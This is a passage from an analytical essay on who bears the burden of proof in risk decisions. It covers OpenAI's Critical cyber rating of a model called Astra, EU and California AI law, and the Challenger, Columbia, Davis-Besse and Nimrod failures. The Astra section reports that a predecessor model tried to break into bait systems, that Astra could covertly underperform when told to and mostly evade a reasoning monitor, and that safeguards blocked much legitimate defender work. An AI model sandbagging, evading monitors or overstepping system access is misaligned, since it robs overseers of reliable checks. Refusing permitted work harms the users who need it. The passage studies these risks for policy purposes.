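Press coverage questioned how much OpenAI had slowed down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that commercial pressure might end the pause early, and pointed out that the containment OpenAI was relying on kept failing. Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That claim deserves some scepticism, because Anthropic had also found evidence of its models breaching real systems during tests.

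The complaint that the pause was partial is correct. OpenAI never said it had stopped all work on Astra, and it restarted the large run for future versions four days before it publicly confirmed that Astra was Critical. A partial pause can still make sense if the remaining work is safe. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure environments first, and a complete halt would have delayed that research too.

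OpenAI's own account supports the complaint that it acted late, at least on containment. It had released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February, but before July it mainly monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI tightened controls on Astra in August, which was early relative to the evidence about Astra, but only after weaker safeguards had failed with another model.

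### Why OpenAI settled on the higher rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence behind the final rating. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI discounted this result because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one case, Astra had also recalled a different flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

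OpenAI's experts then gave Astra well-defended software, including a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas or directions. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded again.

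Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The first definition of Critical requires success against "many hardened" systems. OpenAI chose the Critical rating, although it could have argued for staying at High by citing Irregular's result or by saying that its own experts had tested too few targets to count as "many".

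OpenAI was similarly cautious about biology. Astra refused many of the test questions, so OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. On one test, this raised the score from 63 percent to 90 percent, above the company's 80 percent threshold. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, but acknowledged that laboratory trials might later change that conclusion.

Astra stayed below High for AI self-improvement. It solved 78 percent of a set of real debugging problems from OpenAI's research, short of the company's threshold for High. Quiet downgrades like this can easily escape a burden of proof. OpenAI had little to gain from this one, because a High rating for self-improvement would have required only security controls that Astra already needed for its other ratings.

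### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that it was harder to misuse and better behaved than its predecessor. In the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A harmful exchange would also have to get past separate classifiers before it reached a user. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to selected users and refused a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky.

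To test the model's own behaviour, OpenAI gave it very difficult hacking tasks and left other systems within reach as bait. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, checks its actions and can stop a task. Because the monitor runs alongside the model, a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes.

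Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra, and they had more information than ordinary users get about why their attempts failed. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. But OpenAI's own automated attacks found new ways to get help with developing exploits, and the company added countermeasures and kept testing.

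The monitoring was a weaker part of the case. Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, so reading that reasoning is a less reliable way to detect misbehavior. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11 percent with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

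The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time, could not finish testing Astra as an agent, and did not check whether the model actually evades monitors. OpenAI replied that the evasion occurred mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is reasonable evidence about Astra's tendencies, but it depends on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to say that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings.

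Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether all this was enough. Irregular, the four companies and the UK institute each examined part of the problem, the advisory group recommended release, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. OpenAI took only twenty-five days to go from a possible Critical rating to safeguards it judged sufficient. That speed doesn't prove OpenAI was lenient, since it had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards with each release since February. But "sufficiently minimize" is vague enough that a company with a finished product could reach the same conclusion on weaker evidence.

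As with Opus 4, the high rating was tolerable because OpenAI could build safeguards that allowed it to release the model. The rating changed how the company developed and sold Astra, and probably delayed it somewhat, but OpenAI did not have to give up the product. OpenAI has since invited more outside scrutiny. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Under the 2025 framework, such assessors would advise on the decision but not make it.

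### The cost to legitimate users

OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than the company ultimately intended, and that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including some long-running tasks and some work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, a user might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task that a business ran through OpenAI's programming interface would simply stop.

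People who defend computer systems were likely to lose the most from the limits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities. Defenders often need to show that a flaw can be exploited before deciding how urgently to repair it, and Astra's ordinary safeguards block most of that work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks with standard access and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4 percent and 76.9 percent.

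Vetting therefore removes much of the burden for those who pass it. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and widen access later, so many defenders would have to wait while attackers might turn to other models. Sunstein criticizes strict precaution for leaving out this sort of harm. Precaution also burdens OpenAI, which estimated in August that its internal monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models and described the delays to its research as considerable.

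### If a rival takes fewer precautions

OpenAI's framework allows it to require weaker safeguards if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements for that type of risk on three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
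- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

When OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework had divided AI safety and security experts. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The new clause makes the required level of safeguards depend partly on what rivals do, though it does not let OpenAI drop safeguards altogether.

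The best argument for the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can easily use another model. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost $10 million and a missed danger cost $1,000 million, so the threshold for restricting a model was about a 1 percent chance of danger. Suppose a rival has released an equally capable model with few safeguards, and 90 percent of the harm would now happen even if the company restricted its own model. The harm the company can prevent falls to $100 million, and the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9 percent. Keeping the old restrictions might then inconvenience defenders while doing little to stop attackers.

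The calculation depends on the 90 percent figure, which is very hard to estimate. A second dangerous model gives attackers another chance when the first one refuses their requests or its developer bans them, and it may be good at different things. The company making the estimate also profits if the estimate is high.

Comparisons with rivals can also hide how much risk an industry creates. If each of ten developers independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one is about 9.6 percent. Any one of them can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would reduce this by less than one percentage point. If all ten rely on that argument, none of them will withdraw. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse, and the same worry applies to this clause.

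The third condition limits the damage because, if every developer had to stay more protective than the rival it cited, two developers could not keep undercutting each other. But a careless developer with no such rule could still lower the minimum for everyone else. The required public statement gives outsiders a chance to object, although OpenAI alone judges whether the overall risk has risen. The clause requires no special approval, whereas Anthropic needs its Board and Trust to agree when a similar argument plays a major role.

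Rivals can also affect a decision without OpenAI using the clause. When the advisory group considers whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it must weigh the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The three conditions do not apply to that part of the judgment, so a comparison with rivals could influence a release without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it. OpenAI did not announce any use of the clause for Astra and defended the release by citing its own safeguards.

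## Presumptions of risk in EU and California law

Anthropic and OpenAI rated their own models and could rewrite the rules they used. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes part of that decision away from developers. Under the Act, the largest models count as risky by default, and a developer who disagrees must convince the European Commission, the EU's executive. But for many narrower uses of AI, a developer can overturn the default on its own. California requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and explain any important change to them, but it sets no default rating.

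### The presumption for the largest models

The Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. A general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) is in this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because abilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

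Applying the compute threshold doesn't require deciding what "significantly help" means. The number of operations needed to train a language model is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it needs about 1.08 × 10^25 and falls into the class.

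The developer can usually do this calculation before training starts. The Act's explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that companies plan training well ahead and allocate the computing power up front. A developer must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, as amended in July 2026, sets out how to contest the presumption. When a developer notifies the Commission, it may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. A company whose expensive training run went badly might show that its model performs worse than the leading models on every major test. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. Inconclusive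 evidence therefore leaves the higher rating in place, and the Commission has no financial stake in a lower one. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the developer's duties while the Commission decides.

If a model is below the threshold, the Commission must act to designate it as a systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, using criteria such as the model's test results and number of users. The developer may then ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months. This stops a company from repeating the same argument until the regulator gives in. It could also leave a mistaken designation in place for most of a model's commercial life, since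 companies now replace their leading models within months.

Outsiders may never learn that a developer has contested the presumption. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish the arguments it receives or its reasons for accepting them. A successful challenge would appear only as a model missing from the list. The leading companies probably have little reason to contest the presumption, because they already do much of what the classification requires, while a smaller developer just over the threshold would gain more from a successful challenge.

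The proxy will also become less accurate. As algorithms improve, developers can build dangerous models with fewer operations, and as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed the threshold. The Act's drafters expected this and wrote, in a recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, that the threshold should change with the technology. The Commission can change it, but either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change within three months.

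### Accepting a risk under the Code of Practice

A developer can still sell a model with systemic risk, but it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Until the EU has a formal standard, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply (SpringLex, 2024). Independent experts drafted this code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

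Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model, they define measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must justify how using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. They may continue to develop or sell the model only if they judge each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

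That judgment must include a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after testing, abilities the tests failed to draw out, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 60 percent on some test. The company expects better tools to add 10 points after release, and thinks its testers may have missed another 10. It should then treat any score above 40 percent as having reached the tier. The Code requires only that the margin be appropriate, which leaves its size to the company.

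Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. A company can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip the step if it searched early and found no suitable evaluators, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for similar models makes sense because repeating every test on every minor update would waste the time of scarce evaluators, but it also gives companies a reason to argue that a new model is much like an old one.

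The company sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its detailed justification, its safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company does not need the AI Office to approve the report before release. The AI Office can object afterwards, because the Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The company therefore has to provide the justification, but it is also the first to judge whether that justification is good enough. A bad result from an outside evaluator would make a lenient judgment harder to defend, though the evaluator cannot stop the release.

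### Declaring a system low-risk

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that people build on models. A list called Annex III names sensitive uses, including hiring, education, policing and border control, and a system meant for one of them counts as high-risk by default. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. As the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* sets out, the system must fit at least one of four descriptions:

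- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the papers.

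A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work from personal data, is always high-risk.

The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) decides whether the exemption applies, and it doesn't need anyone's prior approval. It must document its assessment before the launch, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to national authorities if they ask. The default is as cautious as the presumption for large models, but the company that benefits from a low rating can set it aside with its own assessment. An authority has to notice the system and suspect a mistake before it steps in. It can then evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules faces a fine.

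The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the exemption by February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) did not appear until May. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

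The Act makes it harder to widen the exemption than to narrow it. The Commission may add or alter a description if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete one if equally good evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. No change may reduce the overall level of protection. Few of the company frameworks put a comparable limit on redefining a dangerous class.

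### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for exempted systems as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to make EU technology law cheaper to follow. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argued that such systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden". Providers would still have had to document their reasons and hand them over on request. Industry had asked for the change. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) had listed registration among several provisions to remove or narrow because they add "burden without safety gain".

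In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities argued that abolishing registration would encourage providers to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". Registration shows the public why a provider considers its system harmless, and poor reasons can damage the provider's reputation. It also helps employers and schools check a product before using it, and alerts the authorities to the system so that they can request documents about it.

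The authorities also pointed to the Commission's estimate of the savings. At most 1,485 companies would have saved 100 euros each, or 148,500 euros a year. The Commission expected the whole package to save at least 297 million euros. At 100 euros per company, registration would cover its cost if it prevented 100,000 euros of harm in one case in 1,000. The Commission's proportionality argument also assumed that providers claim the exemption correctly, which registration is partly meant to check.

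Lawmakers compromised by keeping the duty to register but removing two items from the form. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Under the amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, a provider must still state which of the four descriptions it relies on, as the European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows. It no longer has to give a short summary of the grounds for the low rating or list the countries where the system is available. Statewatch's *Annex II* preserves the earlier wording, which required both.

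A provider can now register a hiring tool as "preparatory" without telling the public why. The authorities can still read the full assessment, but job applicants, journalists and customers cannot demand it. The change removes the part of the form that would have let them spot a weak argument, and it saves providers very little work because they must write down their reasons anyway. A national authority also can't tell from the entry whether anyone sells the system in its country.

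Nobody has yet seen how providers use the exemption, because the omnibus also postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules mostly won't apply to high-risk systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company with a doubtful system can therefore launch it early and may never have to argue that it is low-risk.

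The omnibus did strengthen one regulator, the AI Office. If the same company makes both a system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises the system in most cases. It can inspect the company's premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties if the company refuses to cooperate. These powers will help only if the AI Office has enough staff to investigate the entries in the database.

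### California's rule on changing a framework

California's governor signed *SB 53* in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law does not set risk thresholds or specify how much risk is acceptable. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the initial proposals were stricter and would also have required outside audits.

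A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This requirement is the same whether the change weakens or strengthens the framework, so the law puts no asymmetric burden on changes. The justification can also come too late to influence a release. OpenAI, for example, released Astra 27 days after suspecting it was Critical. Anthropic's own policy was stricter than the law because it required publication before a change took effect.

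The law prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

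A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but if a commitment becomes inconvenient, it can lawfully weaken the framework first and explain why. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they could be penalised for missing any specific commitment. A company can also keep its ambitious promises outside the legal document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and continued to treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

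Tetlock's experiments give a reason to doubt that requiring a justification will prevent many downgrades if nobody has the power to reject it. A company can explain a change up to 30 days after making it, when it has already committed to its position. Publicity did not stop Anthropic from narrowing its security standard in 2025 or dropping its commitment to pause in 2026.

Publication can still discourage weak arguments by exposing them to criticism. METR, for example, could criticise Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had described it in public. Employees, customers and legislators can use a published justification too, and a company that expects expert readers may drop its worst arguments before publishing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes developers disclose information on their websites, whereas the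 comparable EU duties require disclosure to regulators. Californians can therefore read arguments of a kind that the public in Europe may never see, but California, unlike the EU, has no regulator that can reject them.

California could make its rule asymmetric without writing the thresholds itself. A company could strengthen its framework immediately, but would have to publish any weakening, say, 60 days before relying on it, so that critics had time to respond before it released a model under the weaker rules. The state would need a way to classify mixed changes, such as when Anthropic replaced that commitment to pause with regular risk reports. It could count any change that relaxes even one safeguard as a weakening, which would be simple to apply but would delay some useful reforms.

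## Shuttles, a reactor and a military aircraft: who had to prove what

California's law gives nobody the power to reject a developer's reasons. Space agencies, nuclear regulators and air forces have worked for decades with people who have that power. When their systems failed, official inquiries questioned those involved and gathered the documents, so the record is much fuller than for any AI company. Because these inquiries follow failures, the record can show how a burden of proof fails but not how often it works.

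### The night before Challenger

NASA normally put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly. Before each space shuttle launch, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and managers at several levels reviewed the certificates. In January 1986 managers cleared Challenger through this process, and it broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the decision from the testimony of the people who made it.

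The fault was in the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. When the motor ignited, the joint flexed open slightly, and the first ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. The second ring was not a reliable backup, and since December 1982 NASA had classed the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle.

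On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints. That evening the engineers presented their worries to NASA in a conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

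NASA's managers challenged the recommendation and asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger. He could not, because he still did not have the measurements of how cold affected the rubber that he had been trying to get since October. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its advice.

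Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers who made the decision reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst previous flight and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. At about 11 pm they told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and recommended launching. NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

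The launch director and the two most senior shuttle managers never heard about the argument. Mulloy spoke to one of them at about 11.30 that night, but only about bad weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled.

### A burden that changed sides in one evening

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later. Boisjoly remembered a colleague saying they had been asked to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that the launch was unsafe.

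Nobody could have met that standard, even with perfect knowledge of the joints. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held in the cold. If each of the boosters' six joints of this kind had a one in six chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure was 1 − (5/6)^6, or about 67 percent. But an engineer who had to prove that a particular joint would fail could not have done so, because each joint had a five in six chance of holding.

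The Commission's own finding about a reversed burden concerned a different danger, the ice that had built up on the launch pad overnight. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's engineers had calculated that the ice would miss the shuttle, and one of their directors did not take Rockwell's statement as an objection because it didn't sound like the company's usual ones. The Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous and found that the ice did not cause the accident, but it still wrote that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe".

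The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position on the O-rings at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy, at Marshall, denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason, at Thiokol, testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

### The flights missing from the comparison

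Thiokol had stronger evidence than anyone used that night. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, which made temperature look irrelevant. Including the flights without damage would have shown that damage occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

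If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033

That is about 1 in 300, which slightly overstates the evidence because the Commission chose where to divide warm from cold after seeing the data. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen at 26°F, far colder than any earlier flight. Under NASA's usual rule, that lack of data would have been a reason not to launch, but it weakened the engineers' case once they had to prove that launching was dangerous.

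Caution that night would have required only a short delay. In an earlier call, Thiokol had suggested waiting just until noon or the afternoon. If losing a shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as a day's delay, then by the cost-ratio rule NASA should have waited at any chance of disaster above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. Mulloy had a point that a permanent limit of 53°F would be far more disruptive than a one-day delay, but NASA could have postponed this launch without applying the limit to all the others.

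### Vaughan's rival account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first accepted the Commission's story that managers knowingly took a chance to stay on schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how the archives changed her mind. More than a year into the work, she checked three of the most controversial alleged breaches of NASA's rules and found that staff had followed the rules each time. For example, after serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it before every later flight. The Commission took this to mean that he had ignored it, but a waiver at NASA was a signed document that recorded an extra review and the engineering reasons for an exception.

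Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct, caused mainly by a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage to the joint and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it and decided how much the joint could tolerate, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, that decision became the precedent for accepting the next case, which was sometimes worse.

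The Commission's figures fit this description. The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one by 0.053 inches. By 1984 they were predicting erosion of up to 0.090 inches. They accepted this because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in another kind of joint lost 0.171 inches, although the latest model had predicted at most 0.070. NASA attributed the damage to a leak-testing procedure and kept flying.

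Changes to the paperwork also made the risk look lower. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When asked why, the engineer who had drafted the request answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months. Five days before the launch, NASA staff marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error, but because of it the constraint did not come up in Challenger's final reviews.

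Vaughan explains, as the Commission does not, why the engineers who opposed this launch had helped write the earlier analyses that accepted the damage. She also found that the Commission heard from only seven of the 15 working engineers on the call, all of them opponents of the launch. But she sometimes overcorrects. She accuses the Commission of reporting that a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, had called the joint's design unacceptable in 1977, when he had written only that making no change to it was unacceptable. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the Commission reports his words correctly and adds that he later drafted a memo calling Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Following a procedure also did not make the waivers wise. Boisjoly told Vaughan that her book made the engineers "sound like puppets".

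The two accounts differ over motive, but in both the engineers had to overturn a settled belief that the boosters were safe to fly. If Vaughan is right, years of small decisions had established that belief before anyone applied pressure that night, so the engineers would have faced it even without the pressure. AI companies could gradually come to assume their models are safe in the same way if they clear each one partly because the last caused no disaster.

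### Columbia

NASA reversed the burden of proof again in 2003, after a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. According to the official investigation board's report, engineers assessed the damage with a model tested on objects of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam measured about 1,200. The model predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles, and the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. They wanted photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain any. The board concluded that the engineers had been left to prove the situation was unsafe, which they had little hope of doing without photographs. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. According to Spaceflight Now, the board judged NASA's management practices to be as much a cause as the foam.

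### Davis-Besse: a regulator that wanted proof

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the burden shifted even though the decision lay with a government regulator that could close the plant. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of certain reactors to shut down by 31 December and inspect the nozzles in the reactor lid for cracks, if they had not already done so. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March.

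NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power, says the NRC's staff prepared an order to close the plant by the December date, because inspectors had found cracks at every other American plant of the same type. FirstEnergy resisted, and the NRC shelved the order and accepted 16 February instead. When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor, it found that acid leaking from cracked nozzles had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

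The NRC's Inspector General investigated the delay and reported in December 2002 that the agency seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonably high burden, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. The official standard was much easier for staff to meet, since it allowed a shutdown whenever the NRC lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The informal standard was also circular, much like the one the Columbia engineers faced. Staff had to prove that the nozzles were dangerous, but nobody could inspect them properly until the plant shut down.

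The Inspector General also concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had largely driven the decision. A regulator can reasonably consider those costs, which are part of the cost of a false alarm, when it chooses how much risk to tolerate. The NRC had already made that choice when it set its standard, so if staff then demand stronger proof because a shutdown is expensive, they count the same cost twice.

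Within days, all five NRC commissioners accepted one of the five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" in a reply from their chairman, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). They said the staff had allowed "a slight delay" to investigate "possible cracks". In an interview for Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), an NRC official had already disputed a critic's reading of the December date.

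The NRC's decision to allow the delay looks weak even on what it knew at the time, although nobody then knew about the hole and the Inspector General wrote with hindsight. GAO found that the agency had no guidance written for deciding whether to close a plant. It also found that the agency had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even this low estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC was more receptive to a separate inquiry into its oversight of the acid leaks. In the January reply, *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) agreed for the staff that its programmes needed improvement.

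### Nimrod: a burden met on paper

Britain's Ministry of Defence rightly put the burden of proof on those claiming that the Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, was safe, but this did not prevent a fatal accident. The rules required a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the aircraft was safe to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote one with the ministry's Nimrod team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. They finished in March 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

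The review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a good safety case would have prevented the accident. Fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed, and earlier incidents should have served as warnings, according to the summary of the findings in Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*.

The people who wrote the safety case missed the danger largely because they already believed the aircraft was safe. It had flown for 30 years, and the review, as summarized in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption that it was "safe anyway". They therefore treated the task as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the team set out to document the aircraft's safety from old design records instead of looking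 for gaps in it. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ supported the finished work without reading BAE's reports.

Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Engineers had changed the design during that time, so the early flights were little guide to the safety of the later aircraft. In a speech at the Piper 25 oil and gas conference, Haddon-Cave said the air force had flown the ageing fleet harder from the late 1990s, while the ministry was being reorganised and its funding cut. A record of safe use is reassuring only if the use stays much the same, and the use of AI models seldom does either.

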